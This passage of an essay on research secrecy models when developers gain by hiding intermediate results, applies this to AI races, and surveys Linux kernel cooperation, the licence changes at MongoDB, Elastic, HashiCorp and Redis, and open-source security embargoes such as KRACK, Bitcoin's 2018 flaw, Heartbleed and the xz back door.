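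More competitors would help somewhat. With n equally fast developers and equally hard stages, the threshold in Banerjee and colleagues' paper is n instead of 2, because a developer who hides a result is more likely to lose the credit for it when there are more active rivals. But n would have to be very large to offset a prize of that size, and few organisations can afford the computing power to compete.

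The models also assume that a researcher earns nothing from a result until she publishes it. That is roughly true of a scientist who wants a professorship, but plainly false of a company that can use a private method to improve its products. Suppose A earns c₁ from using stage one, whether or not anybody publishes it. Publishing then yields c₁ + c₂/2 and hiding yields c₁ + 3c₂/4, so A does better by hiding the result, however small the second reward is. Bright and Heesen (2023) argue in *To Be Scientific Is To Be Communist* that commercial research is a different activity from academic science. This difference in how people get paid is a good reason not to apply Heesen's theorem to commercial research.

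A company can also win a reputation without giving its method away. If it releases a product or announces a test score, customers and recruits will see that it is ahead. Scientists once used anagrams in a similar way. In 1610 Galileo announced in an anagram that he had seen Saturn as a "triple star", which established that he was first without telling his rivals what he had found. Heesen's game has no such option, because a player can claim credit for a stage only by letting everyone else start on the next.

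Competitors in these games cannot drop out, either. In *Why Scientists Chase Big Problems* (Bergstrom, Foster and Song, 2016), scientists decide whether a race is worth entering, given the cost of equipping a laboratory and the other work they would have to set aside. If they can publish partial results, some may take credit for the easy stages and leave, even though they would have stayed to the end if only the complete solution earned credit. Open science can therefore slow a project down. In AI, the cost of entry includes chips, so a published method may attract few new competitors to the expensive final stages.

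The calculations above understate the benefits of openness because they assume that A gains only credit from publishing. In free software, A also gets help from outsiders and avoids the upkeep of a private version. If these benefits are worth h, publishing yields c₁ + c₂/2 + h, and with equally hard stages hiding is better for A only when c₂ is more than 2c₁ + 4h. For most programs h is large and c₂ is small, which explains why publishing works so well for them but might fail for a program with an enormous final prize.

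### Results that speed up research

The multiplier k applies only to technologies that help to make their own next version. An AI system that writes code and runs experiments can help its developer with every later stage, whereas a faster way of solving protein structures doesn't make a biologist a better programmer. Even if strong AI has many components, as Goertzel expected, one that speeds up work on all the others gives its owner more than a small lead.

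In the invented example, when both stages are worth the same, a developer hides a result only if k exceeds 2. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has measured how much its models contribute to its own AI research, and in 2026 it reported no sustained doubling of the pace of that research. This is one company's assessment of itself, but it suggests that k is still too low for faster research alone to justify secrecy.

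A model's share of the work is an unreliable guide to k. If AI did a quarter of a laboratory's research instantly and the rest took as long as before, the research would take three quarters of the time, so k would be only 4/3. AI would have to do half the work instantly to double the pace. More ideas to test may not help much if every experiment still has to wait for chips.

The figure for a single hidden result should be lower still. A company's overall pace reflects all its tools, including some that its rivals also have, while k measures only the advantage that one result gives its holder over rivals. A developer that sells access to its best programming model gives competitors part of the speed-up, even if it keeps its methods secret. Its private advantage then comes mainly from what it uses internally before release.

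Even when k is low, a selfish developer can gain by hiding a result. If k is 4/3, hiding is the better choice once stage two is worth more than 1.5 times as much as stage one, instead of twice as much. If stage two is worth ten times as much, hiding is better even with no speed-up. Evidence about k therefore matters most for developers who see AI as a series of comparable commercial improvements. Those who believe in a single overwhelming prize already have enough reason to hide. k could also rise quickly, because the owner of a system that matched human researchers could run as many copies as it had chips for.

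### Why a follower may publish when a leader would not

Whether a scientist gains by hiding a result also depends on how fast she is relative to her competitor. In a technical companion paper, *The Incentive to Share in the Intermediate Results Game* (2017), Heesen works through a case in which two stages earn equal credit but scientists complete stage two 50% faster than stage one. The faster scientist has a reason to hide her stage-one result if she is at least twice as fast as her competitor, while the slower scientist should always share.

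Suppose that stage one pays 1, stage two pays 3, and a leader works four times as fast as a follower. If the leader finishes stage one first, it can expect 3.4 by publishing and 3.68 by hiding. If the follower finishes first, it can expect 1.6 by publishing and 1.28 by hiding. The follower will probably lose the race for stage two whatever it does, so it should publish and take the certain reward for stage one. The leader will probably win that race, and is unlikely to lose the stage-one reward by hiding its result.

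With these rewards and equally hard stages, a developer gains by hiding results once it accounts for more than a third of the two developers' combined speed. A follower that is catching up might therefore stop publishing before it took the lead, even if its values hadn't changed.

A follower's decision is even easier when the leader has found the same result and hidden it. Heesen shows that with only two competitors, the second to finish a stage should always publish. It gets the credit that the leader left unclaimed and tells the leader nothing new. If other competitors are close behind, publishing does give them the result. Even so, a leader's secret is only worth keeping until someone else finds it and has a reason to publish.

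Followers may also publish to hurt the leader. An invention has to be new to qualify for a patent, so a firm that can't win a patent race can publish enough to make the leader's final invention harder to patent. *Strategic Disclosure of Intermediate Research Results* (Gill, 2004) reviews work on this tactic and reports that one in six patents issued to IBM between 1996 and 2001 cited earlier disclosures from the company's own technical bulletin. This at least shows that firms routinely publish such disclosures. The tactic would do little harm to an AI company that relied on keeping its weights secret. A follower could hurt that company more by giving away a product good enough to take its customers, and would gain even more if it owned a complementary asset such as a cloud service.

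Leaders sometimes publish too, and Gill's own model gives a reason. In the model, the leader has an intermediate result and knows how good it is. Disclosing the result helps the rival catch up, but it also signals that the leader means to continue, which may persuade the rival to quit. When competition for customers is weak and development costs are moderate, the leader abandons a poor result, discloses a promising one and hides a very good one, unless the rival could learn very little from it. When development costs are low, the rival will continue whatever the leader discloses, so the leader hides everything. Outsiders who judge a leading laboratory by its papers may therefore be seeing promising results that it published to discourage a rival, while its best results stay hidden.

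A follower that gains by publishing to the world may still be a poor partner in private exchanges. In Haeussler and colleagues' model of two scientists who exchange materials, sharing is most likely when both have the same chance of winning. The stronger scientist loses too much by helping, while the weaker one can turn a probable defeat into a probable win by taking the other's materials and giving nothing back. A follower's published work is therefore weak evidence of whether it would honour a private agreement to share.

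### Scooping and withholding among scientists

All these results depend on how much a researcher loses by coming second. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, measured this in structural biology, where researchers work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. These researchers have to deposit their findings in a public database, the Protein Data Bank, so Hill and Stein could find teams that had solved the same protein at about the same time without knowing of each other. They then compared the team that published first with the team that was scooped.

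According to Kellogg Insight's *Scientists Don't Want to Get Scooped—and It's Hurting Science* (2025), the study covered more than 1,600 races between 1999 and 2017. Scooped papers were almost 20% less likely to appear in a top-ten journal and received 21% fewer citations over five years, but the losing teams were only 2.6% less likely to publish at all. Scientists who came second still got some credit, whereas Boyer and Heesen treat second place as a total loss.

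Hill and Stein also surveyed 877 structural biologists, who greatly overestimated the danger of being scooped. On average, they put their chance at 27%, when it was about 3%, and expected a scooped project to lose 59% of its citations.

Whether a milder penalty for coming second makes developers more willing to share depends on which stage it applies to. In the invented example, both stages are worth 1, speeds are equal and there is no speed-up. Suppose that the winner takes everything at stage two, but a developer beaten to stage one loses only part of its reward. If citations are a fair measure of reward, that loss is 21%, and A can expect 1.645 by hiding and 1.5 by publishing. If A believes that it would lose 59%, it expects only 1.455 by hiding and will publish. So exaggerated fears of being scooped may be helping to keep science open. An AI developer has the most reason for secrecy if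 it thinks that it would lose little by being late with a paper but lose everything by being late with strong AI. The comparison is rough, because Hill and Stein studied near ties, and a team that came second by several years might lose far more.

Fear of losing also makes people publish worse work. In the companion study that Kellogg Insight describes, Hill and Stein found that scientists in the most competitive races deposited their protein structures two months sooner than those working on less sought-after proteins, and their structures were significantly lower in quality. Other researchers often improved these structures later, which Hill and Stein estimate has cost between two and six billion dollars since 1971.

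Those studies concern finished results, whereas Haeussler and colleagues asked about work in progress. They surveyed 1,173 university and public-sector bio-scientists in Germany and the United Kingdom, who rated on five-point scales how willing they were to present unpublished results to everyone and to give data or materials to a colleague who asked. The estimated probability of the most open answer was 26% for sharing with the whole community and 12% for sharing with one person.

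Scientists who reported tougher competition in their field were less willing to share in either way. This fits poorly with the prediction that more rivals make sharing more attractive, although tough competition may also indicate a larger prize, which is how Haeussler and colleagues interpret it. Scientists who thought patents important to their reputation were also less willing to share. Scientists who held more patents, or who spent more time advising companies, were less open with the community at large. These are correlations between questionnaire answers, and people who say they would share may not do so when asked. The survey also couldn't test whether leaders share less than followers, because it recorded nothing about the person asking.

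Scientists who thought their field practised open exchange were also more willing to share in both ways, especially with the whole community. Heesen's theory doesn't need such beliefs, since his scientists would share for the credit even if nobody expected them to. The finding fits more easily with Strevens's view that scientists share as part of a bargain, which could break down if others saw a few prominent members of the field stop sharing.

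## Linux and the company-owned projects that closed their licences

Rival companies have improved the Linux kernel together for decades. The kernel is the core of the operating system and manages memory, processor time and hardware. Linus Torvalds published the first version in 1991 and adopted the GPL the next year. He still decides what goes into the main version. MongoDB, Elastic, HashiCorp and Redis each ran a successful free program for years, then stopped releasing new versions under free licences. The companies in both groups wanted to make money, but nobody was in a position to close Linux.

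### Who writes the kernel

Torvalds releases a new version of the Linux kernel about every ten weeks. Jonathan Corbet, who edits the Linux news site LWN, counts the changes in each release and traces them to the contributors' employers. *Development statistics for the 7.0 kernel* (Corbet, 2026) reports 14,251 changes by 2,362 people, who worked for at least 225 employers. *Development statistics for 6.19* (Corbet, 2026), which covers the previous release, also shows which companies employ the maintainers who accept other people's changes.

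| Company | What it mainly earns money from | Changes written, 6.19 | Changes written, 7.0 | Others' changes accepted, 6.19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intel | Processors | 11.1% | 10.8% | 9.5% |
| Google | Advertising, cloud services | 7.7% | 7.5% | 9.9% |
| Red Hat | Support for Linux | 5.8% | 6.5% | 4.9% |
| AMD | Processors | 4.3% | 6.6% | 6.5% |
| Qualcomm | Phone chips | 3.4% | 5.6% | 4.3% |
| Meta | Advertising | 2.6% | 3.0% | 11.8% |
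| Huawei | Network equipment, phones | 1.8% | 2.0% | 1.8% |
| Arm | Processor designs | 1.4% | 1.6% | 8.9% |

The five largest known employers together accounted for only 37% of the changes in version 7.0. Unpaid contributors wrote 4.2%, and Corbet could not identify an employer for another 11.7%. For a release from early 2008, LWN had put the unpaid share at 14.1%, Red Hat's at 10.4% and IBM's at 8.2%. IBM has since bought Red Hat, but it accounted for only 1.8% of the changes in 7.0 under its own name. A leading contributor can therefore do much less without the project failing. Participation is still growing. BayLibre (2026), a company that contributes to the kernel, reported 16,418 changes by a record 2,652 people in version 7.2, released in August.

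In these counts, a corrected comment and a redesigned file system are one change each. By lines of code, AMD comes first in 7.0, with 17.2%, and nearly half of that is a single developer's work on its graphics driver, the part of the kernel that operates AMD's graphics chips. Intel can read AMD's driver but can't use it to sell Intel chips. AMD's graphics chips are a complementary asset, which AMD can sell more easily when every copy of Linux supports them.

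Much of the cooperation between chip makers therefore consists of each company making its own products work in a shared system, which requires little sacrifice. But some contributions help competitors directly, such as improvements to networking, memory management or file systems, which are as useful to one cloud company as to another. Corbet notes that Meta contributes a good deal to the core of the kernel and employs maintainers who handle many patches from other companies.

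### What the GPL makes a company do

The GPL requires a router maker to offer its customers the source code of its modified kernel because it distributes that kernel to them. Meta can keep its changes private when it runs a modified kernel only in its own data centres. The GPL's condition on distribution can therefore hardly explain why Meta's maintainers accept more of other people's changes than maintainers at any other company do.

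The GPL is better at preventing anyone from closing the shared version. Torvalds never asked contributors to hand over their copyright, so they or their employers keep it. Contributors certify only that they have the right to submit the code under the kernel's licence. Anyone who wanted to sell a closed Linux would need permission from thousands of copyright holders, including Intel, AMD and Google, or would have to replace their code. Many of the holders would be hard to find. Corbet followed 5,424 people who first contributed between early 2019 and mid-2022, and 36% of them never contributed to another release.

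Torvalds cannot change the kernel's licence by himself either, because its copyright is spread among many holders. The kernel uses version 2 of the GPL, without the usual clause that lets users choose a later version. Torvalds disliked version 3, which the Free Software Foundation published in 2007, but even if he had liked it, he could not have adopted it without the other copyright holders' agreement.

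This gives contributors a reason to trust one another. When Intel publishes an improvement, it knows that neither Google nor any future owner of Linux can put it into a closed kernel and sell copies. Google can still use the improvement privately and keep its own improvements unpublished.

### The cost of a private kernel

A company that keeps a change to the Linux kernel private has to update it whenever the public kernel changes in a way that affects it. Kernel programmers often alter internal functions, and by custom whoever alters one also fixes all the code in the public kernel that depends on it. The company has to fix its private code itself, while dealing with some 14,000 public changes every ten weeks. Once the public kernel includes the company's change, other people do most of this work for free.

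The company can put off updating its private changes for new kernels by staying on an old one, but then it has to copy newer features and security fixes into the old version. An article on LWN describes how device makers freeze their kernel early and keep it across several products. The copied features accumulate until the company's kernel is so unusual that the company is isolated from the people who could help. Even Google found this laborious. In 2009 one of its engineers told a meeting of kernel developers that the company maintained about 1,200 private patches, roughly a quarter of which copied features from newer kernels.

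An invented example shows when a private change is worth keeping. Suppose the change earns its owner 10 in the first release cycle, and its earnings halve each cycle after that as competitors catch up. Refitting it costs 2 per cycle. The owner gains 8, then 3, then 0.5, but would lose 0.75 in the fourth cycle, so it should keep the change private for three cycles, or about seven months, and then publish it. If refitting cost nothing, or if the change kept earning 10 indefinitely, upkeep would never give the owner a reason to publish.

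### What makers of embedded Linux held back

The economist Joachim Henkel studied this choice among companies that use embedded Linux, which runs in devices such as phones, routers and machine controls. Companies write nearly all of it because hobbyists seldom own the hardware. For *Software Development in Embedded Linux* (Henkel, 2003), he interviewed twenty people, eleven of them at firms or projects that contributed to embedded Linux. Direct competitors were working on the same public code. MontaVista, for example, had six people working on the version for PowerPC processors, alongside staff from at least three rivals.

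These firms kept some work back. They had to give the source code only to their customers, who had little reason to pass it on. Once a customer's device reached the shops, every buyer could ask for the code, so it usually became public after about a year. But the firms also shared a great deal of code well before the licence required it, and Henkel concluded that the GPL did not explain much of their cooperation. They wanted competitors to find faults in their code and build on it. Individual programmers also helped colleagues at rival firms, often without telling their managers.

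A larger survey, *Munich/MIT Survey* (Henkel and Tins, 2004), collected 268 valid responses between November 2003 and March 2004 from people in 39 countries, who found the questionnaire through websites and mailing lists. Respondents estimated how much of its embedded Linux code their firm revealed, counting only code that might be useful to others. The average was 49% for companies and 92% for universities and hobbyists. Among hardware makers the average was 45.5% but the median was 31.5%, because a minority of very open firms pulled the average up. The true figures were probably lower, since about four in five respondents identified with the Linux or open source community, and such people tend to work for firms that share their code.

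When hardware makers gave reasons for revealing code, 65% cited the GPL, about 60% cited bug fixes from others, and 59% cited lower maintenance costs. Firms kept code secret mostly for commercial reasons. They worried that competitors would use the code or learn from it, and some customers wanted software written for them to stay private. Software firms also feared that nobody would pay for something available free. A few respondents said a large competitor might read the code and sue over patents.

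*Patterns of Free Revealing* (Henkel, 2004) reports that firms routinely protected their code while complying with the GPL. They could release it late, give it only to paying customers, or supply a driver in machine-readable form without its source. One respondent instead blamed delays on a lack of time for such "low priority tasks". Forty-five percent of respondents said that companies' reluctance to reveal code held public projects back.

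It is debatable how much of this sharing was voluntary. *Selective revealing in open innovation processes* (Henkel, 2006), the paper on the survey, describes firms that contributed code without being obliged to. *The emergence of openness* (Henkel, Schöberl and Alexy, 2014) says that most firms in that study were obliged to disclose their code and could choose only when. The two descriptions are compatible if firms had to disclose the code to customers first and it reached everyone else later. But the choice of when to disclose is important in a race. A year's delay is a nuisance to a router maker's competitors, and it might be all the time that the developer of a much more valuable technology needs.

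Henkel and colleagues studied component makers that had no legal duty to publish their drivers. These firms had traditionally kept their drivers secret, and customers had accepted this. When customers moved to Linux, they began to expect source code, and some component makers published their drivers in response. These firms then began to compete on openness. Customers could press for source code because they could often buy a similar component elsewhere.

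The trade magazine Industrial Ethernet Book (2009) describes a machine's software as a pyramid with a "uniqueness limit" partway up. A firm can share everything below the limit with competitors, because its special expertise lies above it. Henkel and Tins point out that device makers' products usually differ in hardware or application software, so for most of these firms the operating system is below the limit. Firms have shared a lot of kernel code, but most of it did not determine which of them succeeded against competitors.

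### Android's separate kernel

Google built Android on Linux and added features that phones needed. One of these, the wakelock, let a program prevent a phone from entering its power-saving sleep mode. Google published the code, as the GPL required, but kernel maintainers objected to the wakelock's design. Many of Android's drivers depended on wakelocks, so they could not go into the main kernel either. In early 2010 a maintainer removed the Android drivers already in the main kernel because nobody was working to bring them up to standard. In 2012 maintainers merged much of Android's code back into the main kernel, along with a substitute for wakelocks.

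Anyone could read Google's changes, but published code that the main project doesn't accept remains the publisher's responsibility. The problem grew as chip makers and then phone makers added their own changes to Google's version. Google later estimated in its documentation that as much as half of the kernel code on a phone might come from outside both the main Linux kernel and Google's standard Android version. It responded by pressing manufacturers to use a common kernel and keep their additions in separate modules.

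Honeycomb, the 2011 tablet version of Android, is a better test of what licences did. Google said that it had taken shortcuts to finish the software and did not want anyone putting it on phones. It published the parts under the GPL, a copyleft licence, but withheld the rest of the source, which was most of the system and was under a permissive licence that allows closed versions. It did not release the rest until that November, with the next version. In 2025 Google made all of its own Android development private, and it now publishes source code when a version is finished. Copyleft clearly made a difference with Honeycomb, although it secured only the source of a finished product and did not give outsiders a part in developing it.

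### How four companies changed their licences

The companies that closed their licences had a grievance that no kernel contributor shares. Each had paid for much of the work on its program and hoped to earn the money back from hosting and extra features. The large cloud providers could run the same program on their own servers and rent it out. Amazon began to sell hosted Redis in 2013 and hosted Elasticsearch in 2015. It paid the owners nothing for the software, and the licences did not require it to. Amazon also had data centres and existing customers, complementary assets that the owners lacked.

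| Program | Earlier licence | New licence | Fork or substitute | What came later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MongoDB, a database | Affero GPL | Server Side Public License, October 2018 | Amazon DocumentDB | Hosting became MongoDB's main business |
| Elasticsearch, a search engine | Apache (permissive) | Server Side or Elastic's own licence, January 2021 | OpenSearch | Elastic added the Affero GPL as an option, August 2024 |
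| Terraform, a program for setting up cloud services | Mozilla (copyleft for each file) | Business Source License, August 2023 | OpenTofu | IBM bought HashiCorp, February 2025 |
| Redis, a very fast data store | BSD (permissive) | Server Side or Redis's own licence, March 2024 | Valkey | Redis added the Affero GPL as an option, May 2025 |

MongoDB already used the Affero GPL, which covers programs offered to the public as a service. But a provider that hosted an unmodified copy had no changes to publish, and could keep its own billing and backup software private. MongoDB therefore wrote the Server Side Public License, which requires anyone who sells the program as a service to also publish the software that runs the service, including its monitoring, backup and storage software. Large cloud providers were unlikely to accept that condition. The Open Source Initiative does not recognise the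 licence as open source.

MongoDB could change a copyleft licence because outside contributors had signed an agreement letting the company use their code on other terms. Linux contributors sign no such agreement. Elastic and Redis had an easier task because their permissive licences, Apache and BSD, let anyone put the existing code into a product with stricter terms. Amazon had the same right, but it did not control the original projects or their names.

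Elastic had promised in 2018 never to change the licence of this code, and managers at Redis had given similar assurances, but these promises didn't bind either company. Contributors to the Linux kernel don't have to rely on such a promise, because no single company could change the kernel's licence.

HashiCorp objected mainly to smaller firms, such as Spacelift and env0, that sold services for managing Terraform. Its Business Source License allows most uses but forbids using the software to compete with HashiCorp's products. Each version returns to the earlier free licence after four years, which gives HashiCorp a fixed head start over direct competitors. Ordinary customers could continue much as before.

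All four companies restricted what competitors could do with the source code of the affected programs, but still let people read it. So these cases are better evidence about paying for shared work than about concealing discoveries. A developer of strong AI that feared imitation would have to go further and stop publishing its method.

### The forks

Anyone could keep developing a program from its last free version, but it was harder to take over its name or bring along its users and the people who understood the code.

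MongoDB never faced a major fork, but the new licence didn't stop Amazon from competing with it. In January 2019 Amazon launched DocumentDB, which used none of MongoDB's server code but accepted the same commands, so customers could move with fewer changes to their own programs. MongoDB still did well, and its hosted service brought in about 70% of revenue in the year to January 2025. We can't tell how much the licence contributed, because nearly every database company was moving customers to hosted services in those years.

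Amazon forked Elasticsearch and released the first full version of its fork six months after the licence change. It named the fork OpenSearch because the code was free to copy but Elastic owned the name Elasticsearch. Amazon handed the project to the non-profit Linux Foundation in 2024. By then Elastic had brought back a free licence as one of several choices. Its founder, Shay Banon, said the earlier change had worked, because Amazon was now committed to its own fork and customers no longer confused the two products.

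Terraform's competitors organised a fork. More than a hundred companies signed a manifesto asking HashiCorp to reverse its decision. When it didn't, several of them paid engineers to develop the fork, called OpenTofu, and the Linux Foundation agreed to host it. OpenTofu had a stable release five months after the licence change. Terraform users also depend on thousands of add-ons for different cloud services, which they find through a public registry that HashiCorp runs. HashiCorp restricted the registry to its own version of the program, so OpenTofu had to build another.

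Redis was the easiest of the four to leave, because outsiders did much of the work. Between version 7.0 and the last free version, Tencent employees wrote about a quarter of the changes, and Redis's own staff about a fifth. Engineers at Amazon, Alibaba and Ericsson also contributed. Eight days after the licence change, the Linux Foundation announced Valkey, with support from Amazon, Google Cloud, Oracle and others. Its first leaders included several former Redis maintainers, and nearly all the regular outside contributors followed them.

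Amazon had sold faster handling of simultaneous requests as a feature of its hosted Redis service, which gave it a reason to keep that work private. Its engineers then contributed comparable improvements to Valkey. In the project's own test, version 8.0 handled more than three times as many requests per second as the previous version. Fedora and Red Hat replaced Redis with Valkey in new versions of their operating systems. Amazon also charged up to a third less for hosted Valkey than for hosted Redis, which must have helped adoption, so the switch to Valkey is not purely evidence that users preferred an open project.

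When Redis added the Affero GPL in May 2025, its chief executive, Rowan Trollope, said that the earlier licence change had achieved its aim, since Amazon and Google now maintained their own fork, Valkey, but had damaged relations with the community. Salvatore Sanfilippo, who wrote the original program, had returned to the company a few months earlier and argued for the free licence. The cloud providers stayed with Valkey after Redis added the free licence.

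Redis and Elastic only partly returned to free licensing. Some of Elastic's paid features stayed outside the free licence, and both companies still ask contributors for rights that would let them change the licence again. They also now have an advantage over the forks, Valkey and OpenSearch. Because the forks use permissive licences, Redis and Elastic, which had complained about free-riding, can take improvements from them, but the forks can't take improvements released under the Affero GPL without accepting its terms for the combined program.

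### Control, forks and the value of a lead

No contributor can close the main version of Linux, although any of them may keep a private one. The owner of Elasticsearch or Redis could close the main version in a day, but it couldn't take back the code it had already published. This limited the damage to users, because a group with enough money and skill could fork that code and develop it without the owner. It also limited the owner's gain, because a closed version is worth more than the fork only to the extent that the owner's later improvements, service and name are worth paying for.

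Copyleft may matter less than the number of people who have to agree to a licence change. The database PostgreSQL has a permissive licence, and several companies sell closed products based on it. Its main version has stayed open since the 1990s because volunteers and employees of many firms maintain it, and no one company can decide its terms. Valkey has the same kind of licence that allowed Redis to close, and depends on the Linux Foundation and a mix of backers to prevent another closure. That protection would weaken if one backer came to employ most of the developers.

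We cannot estimate how often company-owned projects close their licences from four well-known disputes, because the many projects that stay open attract less attention. Linux also differs from the four programs in its licence, its ownership and the number of firms that depend on it. Any of these might be enough to keep it open, so we cannot clearly separate their effects.

A more serious difficulty in applying the example of Linux to strong AI is that no contributor to the kernel could have won everything by being first. A better way to schedule programs might save a cloud company a few per cent on its servers, but it would not prevent competitors from finding another. Maintaining a private version could therefore easily cost more than the lead was worth. The GPL would not have made a company share its private version even if the improvement had been worth the whole cloud market.

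A fork would not have helped the others much either. OpenTofu and OpenSearch each needed five or six months to produce a first stable version, and they could take that long because nothing irreversible happened in the meantime. They also started with nearly everything the owner had. If a developer had hidden a decisive result, its competitors would have to start from its last published work, without that result, and catch up before the developer could use its lead to stop them.

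## How open-source projects keep secrets about security flaws

Open-source projects publish nearly everything they do, yet most of them hide a newly found security flaw until they have repaired it, because attackers can read public discussions too. If programmers described a flaw openly on Monday and finished the repair on Friday, they would leave every user exposed for four days. Projects therefore use an embargo, an agreed period in which the people who know about the flaw keep it secret while they prepare a repair. During that period, each of those people could profit by acting on the information before everyone else has it.

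### From private report to publication

An embargo usually runs as follows:

1. Someone finds a flaw and reports it to the project's maintainers at a private address.
2. The finder or the maintainers tell a restricted mailing list of people who distribute the program to users.
3. The maintainers write and test a repair, and the distributors fit it to their own versions.
4. Everyone involved agrees on a date and hour for publication.
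5. At that hour the maintainers publish the repair with an explanation, and the distributors send it to their users.

The restricted list exists because most people get a program through a distribution rather than straight from its maintainers. A distribution is a complete operating system, such as Debian or Ubuntu, that packages Linux with thousands of other programs. If distributors learned of a flaw only when it became public, their users might wait days for a fix that attackers could already study.

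The Linux kernel documentation's *Security bugs* asks people who find a flaw not to contact Linux distributors until the kernel's maintainers have accepted a fix, because the distributors' time limit on secrecy starts with the first message, whether or not a fix exists. No contract binds the people involved, since the kernel's security team isn't a formal body and can't sign a non-disclosure agreement.

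### The rules of the linux-distros list

The best-known restricted list is linux-distros, which the security project Openwall runs. Its members include Red Hat, SUSE and Oracle, which compete for the same customers. Openwall's *Operating system distribution security contact lists* limits embargoes to 14 days from the first message, though Openwall prefers less than seven.

A member may use the information only to repair the flaw for its own users or, in rare and extreme cases, to protect the machines on which those users' security most depends. It may not tell its customers, and it may tell only those colleagues who need to know for one of these purposes and have already accepted the same terms. It may not release even an unexplained repair, since the change could be a clue to the flaw. These conditions remove most of what a company could gain from knowing early.

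When the embargo ends, whoever found the flaw must describe it on a public list, oss-security, in enough detail for people outside the restricted list to repair it. The finder may hold back working attack code for longer. Openwall suggests up to 30 days, roughly the time someone else would need to write the same code. The time others would need to work something out is a sensible limit for any temporary secret, because secrecy no longer protects anyone once attackers have the information.

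The sanctions for leaking are mild, with no fine and no stated procedure for expulsion. A member that leaks must tell the finder and the list at once, investigate, and report how far the information spread and what it will do to prevent another leak. Members still have reason to keep the list's trust, because membership is hard to get. An applicant needs a public record, at least a year long, of releasing fixes within ten days of a flaw becoming public, and someone the list already trusts must vouch for it.

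Most embargoes are short. Openwall (2026) counted 139 embargoed reports between January and October 2026, with a median embargo of 6.73 days. In all of 2025, it counted 79, with a median of 6.99 days. But despite the 14-day limit, the longest embargo of 2026 lasted almost 58 days, for a report that was described as "AI slop" when it was finally posted publicly.

### OpenBSD and the KRACK flaw

In 2017 the researcher Mathy Vanhoef found KRACK, a weakness in the standard that protects nearly all Wi-Fi networks. On 15 July he told the developers of OpenBSD, a free operating system, and proposed to publish the flaw around the end of August. OpenBSD's founder, Theo de Raadt, objected that it was "very discouraging" for a programmer to write a fix and then wait a month to release it. Vanhoef relented and let OpenBSD release the fix before he published, without explaining the change.

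He had meanwhile realised that the fault lay in the standard and not just in a few products. CERT/CC, an American centre that coordinates such disclosures, sent a broad notice to manufacturers on 28 August, and publication moved to 16 October. OpenBSD released its fix on 30 August.

OpenBSD's users therefore had a repair almost seven weeks before the public announcement. This put everyone else at greater risk, because someone who read the unexplained change might have worked out the flaw. Vanhoef wrote in *Key Reinstallation Attacks* that he regretted the compromise for this reason, though he was describing a possible attack, not one that had happened. He added that OpenBSD would in future hear about flaws closer to the end of an embargo.

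It is debatable whether OpenBSD broke its word. Fichtner (2017), in *OpenBSD Repremianded for Patching Krack Attacks Vunerability*, pointed out that 30 August fits the original deadline of the end of August. On that view, other people extended the period of secrecy and OpenBSD declined to join them. The early repair also won OpenBSD admirers, and one user on the same mailing list thought only OpenBSD took its users' security seriously.

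Vanhoef could penalize OpenBSD on his own, because whoever finds a flaw decides whom to tell and when. OpenBSD gained seven weeks on one flaw, but risked getting less advance notice of every flaw he found afterward.

### Bitcoin's partly explained repair

Bitcoin Core is the program that most computers on the Bitcoin network run. On 17 September 2018, its developers received a private report of a flaw that could crash those computers. The report also went to developers of rival currencies whose software shared the same code. Within hours, the Bitcoin Core developers realised that the flaw could also let someone create bitcoins out of nothing. Maxwell (2018), one of those developers, recalled in *On the initial notice of CVE-2018-17144* that the report had expressly ruled this out, so very few people knew at first.

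Bitcoin Core's developers released the fix the next day and described only the crash. *Full disclosure* (2018) explains that they wanted people to upgrade quickly. They could not install the fix on anyone else's computer, so they had to persuade thousands of strangers to do it. Those people needed a reason to hurry, but revealing everything would have shown attackers how much they could gain. The crash was serious enough to justify an urgent upgrade, and the same fix dealt with both problems.

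The more serious problem stayed secret for about three days, including two after the repair was public. On 20 September someone described it on a public forum, according to CryptoGlobe's *Recently discovered bitcoin vulnerability is even worse than previously thought* (2018), and the developers then published a full account. By that time more than half of the computing power that maintains Bitcoin's ledger was running repaired software. According to Bitcoin Optech's *CVE-2018-17144*, nobody exploited the flaw on the main network. After the full disclosure, someone did exploit it on a test network, whose coins are worthless. The short delay probably provided some real protection.

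The secret was harder to profit from than it looked. The people who knew it could in principle have made themselves very rich, but the ledger is public, so others would probably have noticed the extra coins, and a currency that people could counterfeit would have lost much of its value. The developers' method also had a drawback, because users who read the first notice underestimated the danger and may trust the next one less.

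### Few maintainers and many possible readers

Anyone can search open-source code for errors, as Hibbard wanted people to do with an AI's design, but often very few people do. In 2014, OpenSSL, a free library that encrypts internet traffic, protected a large share of the world's websites but had one full-time developer. It received about $2,000 a year in donations, though its programmers also earned money from contracts.

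In April of that year the public learned of Heartbleed, a mistake in OpenSSL that let strangers read fragments of a server's memory, sometimes including passwords. A contributor had introduced it and the reviewer had missed it. It had been in released versions for two years when a Google engineer and a Finnish security company found it independently, within about a week of each other. OpenSSL had planned to disclose it on 9 April, but did so on 7 April after learning of the second discovery, because two finders in a week suggested there might be a third.

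The publicity brought in about 9,000 dollars in small donations within days. Google, Microsoft, Amazon and other large companies then pledged more than three million dollars over three years to a fund for neglected projects, which paid for two full-time OpenSSL developers. These companies had been free-riding on OpenSSL for years. Each could leave the dull work of checking the code to somebody else, though none of them was hiding anything. Linus's law depends on how many people read the code, and that number can be very small even when the code is important to everyone.

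Many Linux systems rely on xz, a set of tools for compressing files. One unpaid volunteer, Lasse Collin, had maintained it for years when, in 2021, someone using the name Jia Tan began sending him useful improvements. Other accounts, which may have belonged to the same people, complained that the project was moving slowly and pressed Collin to accept help. Jia Tan became a maintainer and, in early 2024, released versions with a hidden back door that could have let its owner into a great many servers.

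Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, was testing a database when he noticed that remote logins were taking about half a second too long. Curious about the delay, he traced it to a back door in xz. He warned distributors privately, then published his findings on 29 March 2024, before the back door had reached most stable systems. Open code helped him investigate, but many people searching for errors might well have missed the back door, because a crucial piece of it was only in the packaged releases and not in the public code that contributors read.

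The case also weakens the argument from the LessWrong debate that sharing is a credible signal of good intentions. Jia Tan shared good work for more than two years. That was little effort for access to so many servers, so a patient attacker could find it worthwhile to send the signal. Winning a race to strong AI could justify a much longer pretence.

### When AI systems find the flaws

In 2025 maintainers mostly complained about nonsense reports of security flaws. The developers of curl, a data-transfer program that runs on billions of devices, paid rewards for reports and received fluent, AI-written descriptions of flaws that did not exist. The lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, ended the rewards at the start of 2026. Better reports then replaced the nonsense and came even faster. In his October 2026 slides, *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, Stenberg (2026) estimated that each report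 takes hours or days to assess and noted that few include a fix.

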